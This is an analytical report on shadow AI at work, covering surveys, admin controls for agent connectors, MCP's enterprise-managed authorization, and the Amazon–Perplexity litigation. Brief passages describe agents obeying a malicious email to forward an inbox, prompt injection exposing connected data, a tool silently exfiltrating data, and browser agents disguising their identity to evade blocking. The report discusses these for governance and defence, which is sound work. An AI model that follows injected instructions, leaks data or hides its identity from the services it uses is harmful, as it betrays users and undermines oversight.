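The best independent survey of how employees use AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The University of Melbourne led the design and analysis, in collaboration with the consulting firm KPMG. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, the survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers. It found that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work. Canale and Soulis report that 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies and that 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports 57% for concealment in the same survey, possibly because the figure comes from a differently worded question.

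Someone may conceal their use of an approved tool to take credit for the work, so concealment doesn't always mean a rule was broken. The 44% is therefore the better figure for unauthorised use, although it relies on people knowing their employer's policy.

More recent figures come mainly from companies with something to sell:

- Four in five AI tools run without IT oversight, according to Reco, which sells AI security. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, explains that Reco analysed anonymised records from large enterprises, along with public data on MCP servers and software vulnerabilities. The 80% is a share of tools, so an app that one person tried counts as much as one that a whole department uses every day.
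- Half of workers use unapproved tools every month, according to Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, an article that TechRadar tags with the name of Ricoh, a seller of office equipment and services.
- Two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*. TechRadar tags this article with PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents.

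These companies gain when employers worry about unapproved AI. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but the surveys match the Melbourne study only in finding that such use is common. They measure different things, so the difference between 44% and 66% isn't evidence of growth.

None of the surveys separately counts agents that employees have built without permission. Most of the uses of unapproved AI that *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists are drafting, summarising, coding and analysis. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot discloses that contract but doesn't give the chatbot access to the filing system. The surveys show that many employees will use AI without asking, which makes unapproved agents likely but doesn't establish how many there are.

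### Control by IT or supported autonomy

One argument for central control, which seems reasonable, is that the party that bears the loss from a mistake should decide how much risk to take. If Dana's agent sends payroll records to a supplier, her employer has to deal with the regulator, the affected staff and any compensation claims. Dana saves some time on Friday but could never cover the cost of a leak. IT staff can also see when five departments have built the same agent, or when two harmless connectors become dangerous in combination.

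Several findings support this position. Builders are overconfident about their work, business managers raise security less often than IT managers, and many people who break the rules don't know them. Canale and Soulis report that among the breached organisations IBM studied in 2025, those with high levels of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. However, IBM sells security products, and a company with a lot of unapproved AI may have other weaknesses that make its breaches expensive.

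But the IT department is only one part of the employer. IT staff may get the blame for a leak and no credit for the hours Dana saves, which gives them a reason to refuse too often. They also can't tell whether a $90 dinner in Lisbon complies with the expense policy. The argument from loss supports letting whoever the employer has made responsible for the data or the money decide, which could be the head of HR or the finance director.

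Supporters of autonomy reply that the people who do the work know what it requires. Dana has seen hundreds of receipts and knows which ones cause trouble, and each step between her and a programmer can lose some of that knowledge. She can build a useful agent openly if she has an approved platform, some training and someone to ask, but she may build one without telling anyone if she doesn't.

Haag and Eckhardt describe this last danger as a vicious circle. Employees turn to shadow IT because the official tools or rules get in their way. A ban is a bigger obstacle, so they hide what they do. Haag and Eckhardt expected this pattern but left it for other researchers to test, and the evidence since then is suggestive but thin.

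*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, includes people who secretly used generative AI at companies that had banned it, three of them on their personal laptops. One, who sometimes supervises other employees, had knowingly ignored colleagues' use and expected to keep doing so. These participants had an unusually strong reason to ignore a ban, since some relied on AI to keep up with sighted colleagues. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition left almost as much risk as doing nothing, but such a model's result depends on how many people its designers assume will disobey.

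Two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools, so many people ignore bans. But this figure doesn't show how many others stopped using the tools, or how much more often the same workers would have used them if their employer had allowed it. Finding out what bans achieve would require comparing similar companies with and without them.

A ban may also work better on agents than on chatbots. Anyone can open a chatbot on a phone, but Dana's agent needs access to the company's mailbox and accounting system, which her employer can refuse. She could still forward the receipts to a private address and have a personal agent read them. Fewer people would go to that trouble, but the company would know even less about where its data was.

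The two positions are closer than they sound. A study that Binzer and Winkler cite found that central IT governance and support from top management both made companies more likely to adopt citizen development. Clear central rules and employee-built software can evidently coexist, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about which agents need permission before they run.

The number of people who use an agent is a poor basis for deciding who oversees it, because an agent with a single user can do a great deal of damage. Earlier practice would leave small tools with the department and send widely used ones to IT. But if Dana alone uses an agent that can release payments, it needs more scrutiny than Notion's BudgetBot, which answers every department head's questions from a few pages of spending guidelines. A company could sort agents by what they can read and change, and by whose data it is.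 Dana could then freely build an agent that drafts claims from her own team's receipts, but she would need finance's permission before it could release payments and HR's before it could open payroll files.

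## How an employer approves connectors centrally

If Dana's company wants her to build freely with her own team's receipts but ask before opening payroll files, someone has to turn that rule into settings. Microsoft's February security post and OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describe the main ones.

| What the company decides | Copilot Studio | ChatGPT workspace agents |
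|---|---|---|
| Who may build | Access to an environment | Role permissions for running, building and publishing |
| Which connectors and actions exist | Data policies and connector action control | App access by role, with read and write actions on or off |
| Which connectors one agent may combine | Groups of connectors that can't mix | Settings for each app separately |
| How widely a builder may share | A cap on the number of recipients | Permission to publish in the directory |
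| Which agents exist | Power Platform Inventory | Admin console and compliance logs |

### What the settings stop and what they miss

An employer can allow only people it has chosen, and perhaps trained, to build agents. This doesn't limit which agents they build, so an employee who may build an agent that sorts receipts may also build one that reads payroll.

The list of permitted connectors gives the employer more control, because Dana can't use a payroll connector that nobody has enabled. Which connectors are enabled at first depends on the company's plan. New ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set of apps, and apps added later generally stay off until an administrator reviews them. On the Business plan, apps are on by default, so the administrator has to find the ones to turn off.

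For many apps, an administrator can also allow reading but not writing. A separate setting determines whether actions added to an app later start out enabled. For example, an administrator might approve an accounting app that can only look up suppliers, and choose "Enable all new actions". If the vendor later adds an action that releases payments, it will be enabled without anyone at the company reviewing it first.

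Controls on content are coarser. An administrator can block a whole shared drive in Google Drive, but not a single folder or file within it. If HR keeps payroll in a folder on the drive that finance uses every day, the administrator has to block the whole drive or leave the payroll folder accessible. For Outlook, ChatGPT can skip messages with a chosen sensitivity label, but this setting doesn't check the labels inside attachments.

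Copilot Studio also lets a builder have an agent send a request straight to a web address, using an HTTP Request action instead of a connector. Microsoft warns that these requests often bypass the checks that connectors provide. It advises administrators to confine the action to development environments and restrict it where people publish and share agents.

Power Platform data policies also let an administrator sort connectors into "Business" and "Non-business" groups, and one agent can't use connectors from both. This would stop an agent from reading the accounts and posting them to a social network. It would do little to restrict Dana's agent, since her mailbox and the accounting system are both business tools. A mail connector can also leak data on its own, by reading a confidential message and sending it to a stranger. Limiting who the agent can email addresses that risk more directly.

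Sharing limits have a similar weakness. In a Managed Environment, which adds extra controls, administrators can cap how many people receive an agent. A cap of 20 would stop Dana from offering hers to the whole company, but one of the 20 could be an intern who shouldn't see the files. In ChatGPT, an administrator who withholds permission to publish in the directory should check whether builders can still share an agent by link.

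An inventory helps an employer find agents that get past its connector controls. Microsoft's inventory lists every agent in the employer's environments, with its owner and recent use, in nearly real time. Microsoft also offers a search for published agents that have been unused for 30 days, though the results would probably include agents that are still needed but run rarely, such as one that prepares quarterly accounts. OpenAI's compliance tools, available to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers, also provide each agent's full configuration, every change to it and a trace of every run. About 99% of events reach the logs within 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a payment. Neither company's inventory reliably shows an agent that Dana builds in another product.

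An administrator could get all of these settings right without anyone asking what Dana's agent is for. Power Platform's deployment pipelines can require approval before an agent goes live. Microsoft recommends them to catch passwords that builders leave in their agents, but a reviewer could also ask about the agent's purpose then. OpenAI tells administrators to define their own review process before broadly rolling out agents that can write to other systems.

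### From the employee's consent to the administrator's

Administrators have long been able to consent to permissions for everyone in an organisation. Some of ChatGPT's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint actions need permissions that only an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, can grant. A ChatGPT administrator prepares the request, which can cover several apps. The Entra administrator, who may be a different person, must then accept the whole request or cancel it, because the final screen has no checkboxes for individual permissions.

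That approval doesn't connect anyone's account, so Dana still has to sign in to Outlook from ChatGPT. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP, removes that step. Okta, which sells identity software, calls the method Cross App Access. MCP adopted it in November 2025, according to Okta's *Cross App Access extends MCP to bring enterprise-grade security* (2025), and the Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable in June 2026. The specification for its central credential, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), is still an internet draft.

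OpenAI is not among the companies that announced support, so suppose that Dana's company uses Claude instead, signs people in through Okta and keeps its expense policy in Notion. Three people have to set this up, according to Notion. An Okta administrator adds a connection between Claude and Notion and assigns the groups it covers. A Notion owner confirms the address of the company's Okta account, and a Claude administrator turns on the connector and tests it. After that, the process runs as follows:

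1. Dana signs in to Claude through Okta. Okta gives Claude a signed statement of who she is and a long-lived refresh token.
2. When Claude needs the expense policy, it sends Okta one of these as proof of Dana's identity and asks for access to Notion, usually with a list of scopes.
3. Okta checks the administrator's policy to see whether Claude may act at Notion for someone in Dana's group. It can refuse, or grant fewer scopes than Claude requested.
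4. If the policy allows the request, Okta signs an assertion addressed to Notion's authorization server, the system that issues Notion's tokens. This assertion is the ID-JAG, short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. In the draft's example it lasts five minutes.
5. Claude presents the ID-JAG to Notion's authorization server, which checks the signature, the addressee, the expiry time and that Claude is the application it names. The server matches the assertion to Dana's Notion account, applies Notion's own rules and issues an access token.
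6. Claude uses the token to read the policy.

Dana has seen a sign-in page but no consent screen. A connection to Notion lasts up to eight hours, after which Claude can repeat the exchange without involving her. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* says Claude can keep doing this for as long as Okta's refresh token remains valid.

### Where it works

Claude is the main agent platform that supports the extension. Anthropic made the feature generally available on its Team and Enterprise plans on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS's *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026). Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's editor for programmers, supports it too.

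Anthropic lists ten connectors that administrators can provide this way: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase. The search company Exa also supports the extension, and Okta has announced more than 25 further integrations for Cross App Access. Anthropic's ten include no mail provider or accounting system, so Dana's agent could get the expense policy automatically, but she would still have to connect her mailbox and the ledger herself.

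The choice of identity provider is narrower still. Anthropic, Notion and Exa each say they support only Okta. Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication (XAA)* records requests from customers who use Microsoft's identity provider, which Atlassian has not formally tested for this purpose. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) describes the authors' work to add the method to Keycloak, a free, open-source alternative. Keycloak still classes the feature as experimental and advises against using it in production.

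Companies can also do the exchange without an outside identity provider. In a beta version that Anthropic describes, Claude signs the assertion itself, and Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication* explains how to accept it. An administrator still chooses which roles get the connector, and Atlassian must still be configured to trust Claude's signature. But the platform requesting access also vouches for the employee, so a security failure at Anthropic could affect both the request and the check on it.

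### What the employer has approved

Here is a shortened ID-JAG for Dana, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "company-okta",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "notion",
  "client_id": "claude",
  "scope": "pages.read",
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

Most of these entries work as they did in the delegated token for Dana's mailbox. The new ones are "iss", which names the issuer, and "client_id", which names the agent platform. As with an ordinary OAuth grant, no entry identifies Dana's expense agent or its job. Suppose she builds a second agent to search Notion for performance notes about her colleagues, some of which she happens to have access to. Claude could obtain the same permission for that agent, and neither Okta nor Notion could distinguish it from the first.

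The format has an optional "act" entry that could name the agent. Parecki and colleagues leave the method for verifying it to later specifications, and they warn that knowing the application is no substitute for knowing who is acting. In their example, an AI agent has its own registration with the identity provider, so the "client_id" entry would identify it. This could suit an agent that a software company sells as a product, but Dana's agents would share Claude's registration with everything else people build there. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), proposes common rules for naming the agent, which would at least let Notion tell her two agents apart.

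An ID-JAG can also carry more detailed permissions than a scope, such as permission to read messages in chat channels. A company could use these to limit what Claude can reach for everyone in finance. But they still describe data and operations, so permission to read the expense policy could also cover the performance notes, which might be in the same part of Notion.

The administrator, acting for the employer, has now approved Claude's access to Notion for people in Dana's role. This gives the employer more authority than it had when Dana connected her own accounts, because her click gave the agent access whether or not her employer had agreed. But nobody has decided what her agent should do in Notion, or what any other agent built in finance should do there. The administrators who set up the connection may also have no authority over HR's pages.

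The new arrangement makes it easier for a shared agent to use each person's own account. Lee wouldn't have to sign in to Notion before running Dana's agent, so Dana would have less reason to lend him her access. Parecki and colleagues also allow a service to create an account for someone who has never used it, if its policy permits. That could help a team like Duffy's, whose members had no ServiceNow accounts, once ServiceNow and the agent platform both supported it. The arrangement wouldn't help with a request that belongs to no particular employee, because every ID-JAG has to identify one.

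### Consistent rules and a single record

The MCP project begins its case for the extension with the faults of individual consent. Each new employee has to connect services one by one, and the company's exposure depends on what each employee accepts. Tabata and Obuchi add that repeated requests cause consent fatigue. Wu and colleagues found that people are also poor at judging what an agent needs, so a company that removes Dana's consent screen loses a safeguard that wasn't very reliable.

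Individual consent can also push people into worse habits. Before Supabase, a database service, adopted the extension, only an organisation's owners could authorise a connection to Claude. Supabase's chief information security officer says in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* that the alternative was to give the whole team personal access tokens. With the extension, employees get a connection limited to the projects and permissions they already have.

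The single audit trail is useful, but it covers grants of access and not what an agent does with them. In the ordinary OAuth flow, Okta has no record that Dana has connected Claude to Notion, because the two applications connect directly. With the extension, Okta takes part in every new grant and can record it, but Claude then sends its requests for pages straight to Notion. As InfoQ (2026) notes, the design separates identity policy from the tool call. Okta writes that Cross App Access helps ensure that "every agent action is logged", but Okta's own records can't do this because the actions don't pass through Okta. To find out which pages Dana's agent read, an investigator would need records from Claude or Notion. Notion's audit log records each member's first managed connection.

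Central approval can also replace a control the company already had. With Atlassian, the identity provider's policy replaces the list of domains that may connect through MCP, whereas Notion keeps its list of permitted AI apps in force alongside the new system. An administrator who turns on both connectors might assume they work the same way.

### Access that nobody asked for

One objection is that the extension gives people connections they never wanted. An IT engineer quoted in Anthropic's announcement reports that 2,000 employees now have their connectors on the first day. If that company enabled all ten connectors for everyone, ten decisions would create 20,000 connections, many of which employees might never use. Each connection lets Claude read whatever that employee can read, and adds another source of data that a prompt injection could expose.

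Notion says Claude gets exactly the access the member already has. The permissions are the same, but Dana may be able to open hundreds of pages she has forgotten about, and an agent can search them all in seconds. Administrators can reduce the exposure by giving a connector only to selected roles and limiting its scopes. Anthropic suggests starting with one team.

Dana also loses the chance to refuse. Her employer has a good claim to decide how its software handles its own records, so it would be hard to argue that every employee should have a veto. But she may know things the administrator doesn't, such as that her notes from a meeting about a colleague's illness are on a private Notion page. With a consent screen, she would at least have learned that Claude was about to get access to them. Even if the company doesn't ask each employee for permission, it could tell them which services it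 has connected and what Claude can read there.

The argument from the employer's interest is weaker outside work. Parecki and colleagues also describe a company using the method to connect its customers' accounts to outside services without separate prompts. The company doesn't have the same right to share a customer's data that an employer has to share Dana's expense claims, and the customer may have no administrator to complain to.

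### Personal accounts

The MCP project says the extension makes it easier to keep work and personal accounts apart, because employees no longer choose which account to connect. How well this works depends on whether an administrator requires the connector to use the identity provider every time or also allows individual sign-in. If individual sign-in is on, Claude falls back to it when the managed connection fails, and Dana again chooses which account to connect. Some companies will want to keep the fallback because it prevents an Okta fault from locking everyone out. Employees can also still add their own connectors.

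Accounts outside the company's Claude organisation are a larger gap. Okta points out that people can connect a personal Claude account to services they use at work. Managed connections don't automatically prevent this, and in Notion, individual connections from other AI tools keep working. Dana could connect her work Notion account to an assistant she pays for herself, and Okta would have no record of the grant. The company could block the assistant using Notion's list of permitted AI apps. But if the assistant is Claude, a list of products may not distinguish her account from the company's.

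A ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask OpenAI to stop accounts with the company's email domain from connecting to ChatGPT workspaces that the company hasn't authorised. Dana then couldn't add her work mailbox to her personal ChatGPT. The restriction covers a fixed list of apps, including Gmail, Outlook and Notion, and it leaves existing connections in place. A separate setting limits which email domains people can connect inside the company's own workspace. Administrators have to list the allowed domains for each app, since an empty list allows every domain.

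### Early experience

Published accounts are favourable, but most come from customers and partners that Anthropic chose to quote. They say new employees used to face a queue of approvals and now find everything connected. This is good evidence that the extension removes the work of signing in. None of them reports whether fewer people connected the wrong account or whether agents read things they shouldn't have.

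In *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth*, the security specialist Rebholz writes that every company should turn the feature on as soon as it can, and that it is better than Anthropic's earlier role settings. He also warns that it solves only part of the problem, but enough to make people think they have solved all of it. A company would make that mistake if it stopped reviewing individual agents because Okta now controlled the connectors.

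Atlassian's engineers found that matching the person named in an assertion to an Atlassian account was one of the harder parts. Identity providers may identify someone by an email address, an internal code or an identifier meaningful only within one customer's organisation. A wrong match could give Dana's agent another employee's access, so Atlassian requires each assertion to include a verified identity claim. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect reports of incompatibility between independent versions, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) plans to include the extension in a public interoperability test.

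## Whether the connected service can refuse the agent

Dana and her employer may want an agent to use her accounts, but the companies that run those accounts may not. An accounting vendor that sells its own agent might not want customers to use ChatGPT, and a mail provider might decide that an agent platform is careless with data. A dispute about online shopping has led a US appeals court to consider what happens when an account holder permits an AI agent and the service objects.

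### Amazon and the Comet browser

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how the Assistant shops. Suppose Dana asks it to find a kettle on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Dana is logged in, so the Assistant works inside her password-protected account.

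According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon had already complained in November 2024 about an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro", which bought goods through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop using agents in the store until the companies reached terms, but Amazon says Perplexity broke that promise.

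Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and repeated this afterwards. The companies mainly disagreed about the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome and demanded that it stop.

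Amazon sued Perplexity in November. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. In this law, to "access" a computer means to enter it.

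### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of the store until the case was decided. The judge, who had earlier described it as a close call, relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

Power Ventures ran a site that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its promotion triggered messages to users' friends inside Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop, but it continued. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable because, after Facebook's objection, it needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

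By the same reasoning, the customer's permission wasn't enough for Comet to enter an Amazon account. The district court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. It also found that Amazon had met the $5,000 requirement, partly through the hours its staff spent building tools to block Comet. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the district court's order before it took effect.

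### The Ninth Circuit's decision

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. Smith, writing for three judges, concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so Smith treated it as a tool and asked who had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. Smith therefore concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Smith took much of this technical account from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

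*Power Ventures* didn't settle the question of access, because the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and discussed only authorization. Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused, even in a civil suit. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might be guilty of aiding a federal crime. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak, since part of it was that the Assistant might miss the best price.

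Amazon asked the court to reconsider on 18 August, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit.

New facts could change the result, because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. It left open whether Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself counts as entering Amazon's computers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other questions the court did not reach, including whether Perplexity had authorization and whether Amazon's losses qualified. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws,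 such as negligence or trespass law.

### Why the location of the software matters for connectors

Dana's workspace agent runs on OpenAI's servers, which contact her mail provider directly. Perplexity's agent instead communicated through the user's computer, and that fact helped Perplexity most. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't communicate through the user's computer.

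Dana's mail connector isn't unlawful, though, because the provider has registered ChatGPT and accepts its tokens, which gives OpenAI the permission that Perplexity lacked. The location of the software would matter if the provider told OpenAI to stop and OpenAI got in another way, such as by signing in with Dana's password. A court could then find that OpenAI had entered the provider's computers, and would have to decide whether Dana's permission was enough. *Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit distinguished but did not overrule, would favour the provider.

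Some connectors may never have had the service's permission. Suppose the developer of an MCP server for travel bookings made no arrangement with the booking site, and the server signs in with each employee's password and reads the pages. Legally, that server resembles Power's product more than Dana's mail connection, though to her it looks like any other connector. An administrator who reviews a connector should therefore ask whether the service it connects to has agreed to it.

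### Three rules, tried on Dana's agent

Amazon holds that a service may refuse an agent even when the customer wants to use it. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The rule makes sense for security, because Dana's mail provider should be able to cut off a connector for every customer as soon as it discovers that the connector is leaking messages. But the accounting vendor could use the same power to protect its own agent from competition. Goldman, a law professor, argues in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, that operators need a right of refusal to fend off attacks but will claim more of it than they should.

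Perplexity argued that a user who may enter a site may also choose the software she uses to do so. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout. Groups supporting Perplexity argued mainly about the reach of the anti-hacking laws. EFF maintains that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of those laws. Rejecting that reading would protect people from being treated as hackers because of the software they use, but it wouldn't oblige a mail provider to build or keep a connector for ChatGPT.

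At work it is also unclear whose choice counts. Dana's mailbox belongs to her employer, which is the mail provider's customer. If "the user" means Dana, she could connect a tool her employer has banned and claim a right to do so. The rule makes more sense in an office if the employer chooses.

The third rule comes from *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a commentary by a former Davis Polk attorney in the Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Wu considers the agent's location a poor test because agents are moving onto the servers of their providers (the companies behind them, such as Perplexity or OpenAI). Wu argues that courts should instead ask whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, they should presume that the provider has the user's authorization. The service could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular entry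 served the provider's own purposes.

The rules differ most after a service objects. Suppose Dana's mail provider tells OpenAI to stop reading her mail, but OpenAI's servers continue, using a password she supplied. The table shows whether each rule would give the provider a good case against OpenAI under the anti-hacking laws. None of the rules' supporters discusses this situation, so the answers are inferences.

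| What the agent does | Service may refuse | User chooses the tool | Wu's presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records Dana's receipts | Yes | No | No |
| Collects hotel prices from her mail for a product of OpenAI's | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Obeys a malicious email and forwards her inbox | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

Wu's rule handles the first two cases well. It would also cover the agent's search of two years of correspondence for the date of a hotel stay, because an agent's authority extends to acts incidental to the task. The rule works less well for the malicious email. There the agent has departed from Dana's task, but to benefit an attacker rather than OpenAI, so the service couldn't show what Wu requires. That may be the right result for a law against hacking, since OpenAI didn't intend the theft, but it doesn't help the mail provider stop it.

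Lee's question about the trip to Lisbon is also difficult, because the agent runs Lee's errand with Dana's permission to use the mailbox. Wu's test is designed to separate a user's purposes from a provider's, not one user's from another's.

Proof is also a problem, because the service never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that the service can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit. But a connector's requests may reveal very little. If OpenAI searched Dana's mail for receipts and then reused the results in its own product, the mail provider would see only an ordinary search.

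Wu's strongest legal argument relies on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, although his department's policy forbade the search. It treated authorization as a gate that is either up or down, and it warned against turning every breach of a computer-use policy into a crime. Wu argues that Amazon's objection to its customers' choice of software is similar to such a policy, because their passwords still worked and so the gate was up for them.

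That argument is harder to apply to a connector. If Dana's mail provider cancels ChatGPT's registration, her token stops working. That looks much more like a closed gate than a rule about how to use the service once inside. The Supreme Court left open which kinds of limits count as gates, so this distinction remains untested.

### Official connectors and browser agents

With an official connector, the service can decide what access to allow before an agent connects. A mail provider, for example, registers ChatGPT as an application, decides which scopes (permissions) exist, and can withdraw a scope or the whole registration. It could let agents read mail but not send it, or cut off one platform without affecting any other.

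A browser agent needs no such arrangement. It uses pages designed for people and can attempt anything the logged-in user could do, because no scope restricts it. The service must detect the agent before refusing it.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta's launch announcement said Muse can't see passwords, because it uses them from secure storage. An official OAuth connector would have avoided both the identification and the credential problems. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well, according to TechSpot's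 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Other companies are arranging access in advance. Wu describes Shopify's Agentic Storefronts, which let agents find products and pay through Shopify's checkout. Wu also describes a standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe under which the merchant remains the seller. Amazon has an interest on both sides, since its "Buy for Me" feature buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers.

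A service that refuses to offer a connector may get browser agents instead. If Dana's accounting vendor withdrew its connector, she could ask a browser agent to log in as her and type in the claims. The agent would look like Dana to the vendor, which would lose the ability to identify and restrict the application she uses. A narrow connector that can draft claims but can't release payments would probably serve the vendor better than none, provided it is useful enough that Dana doesn't look for another way.

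### Contract terms and account suspension

The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon told Muse's users that an unauthorised agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Those conditions require agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Constantin observes that both the Muse block and the amended complaint against Perplexity rely on contract law.

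A service that loses a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can still win one for breach of contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that copying publicly available data wasn't access "without authorization". The district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

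A service's clearest contract claim is against whoever accepted its terms, often the customer rather than the company behind the agent. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who breach them by using agents. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had done this to anyone using the Assistant. Suing Perplexity lets Amazon oppose the agent without punishing its own shoppers. But if courts keep treating the user as the one who enters the site, services will have more reason to act against users. Goldman warns that people could take on serious legal risk simply for not checking the terms of every site they visit.

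For Dana's work accounts, the contract is usually between her employer and the service. She could put the company in breach by clicking "Allow" for an agent that the accounting vendor's terms prohibit, even if she has never seen those terms. The vendor could stop the agent by suspending the company's account, but that would also lock the finance department out of its books. A vendor that has a connector could cancel it instead, which would stop only the agent and leave the customer's own access intact.

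## How permission spreads beyond the first grant and how it is withdrawn

When Dana clicked "Allow", she gave ChatGPT permission to read and send her mail. Since then her agent has copied hotel bills into the accounting system, posted in the team's Slack channel and read messages from colleagues who have never heard of it. If the agent starts handing work to a second agent, the same permission may have to cover that too. If she decides to withdraw it, she will need to know where the permission and the data have gone.

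### From one connector to the next

On Fridays the agent reads a receipt through the mail connector and writes a claim through the accounting connector. The mail provider has agreed to let ChatGPT read, and the accounting vendor has agreed to let it write, but neither company has agreed to the transfer between them or can see it. The authority for the transfer comes from Dana's job and her manager's approval, which cover turning receipts into claims.

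That covers the amount, the date and the name of the hotel, but not everything else the agent reads. Suppose a colleague attaches a doctor's letter to explain a cancelled flight, and the agent copies it into the notes on the claim. Anyone who can open the claim can now read the letter. Each step used a permission that Dana had granted, but nobody had decided that the accounting system should hold medical letters.

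Outgoing email makes this harder to control. Microsoft points out that when a model writes an agent's emails, it chooses the recipient and content only while the agent is running.

A connector can also change after Dana has approved it. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and accepting the same inputs. Dana's agent would keep calling it. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving every tool operation an "effect contract" that lists what data the operation may send, who receives it and what the operation may change elsewhere. Other software could then compare the contract with the approved policy before each call. This check would miss a leak that the contract leaves out, though, and the supplier who changed the tool may also be responsible for updating the contract.

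### The colleagues whose messages the agent reads

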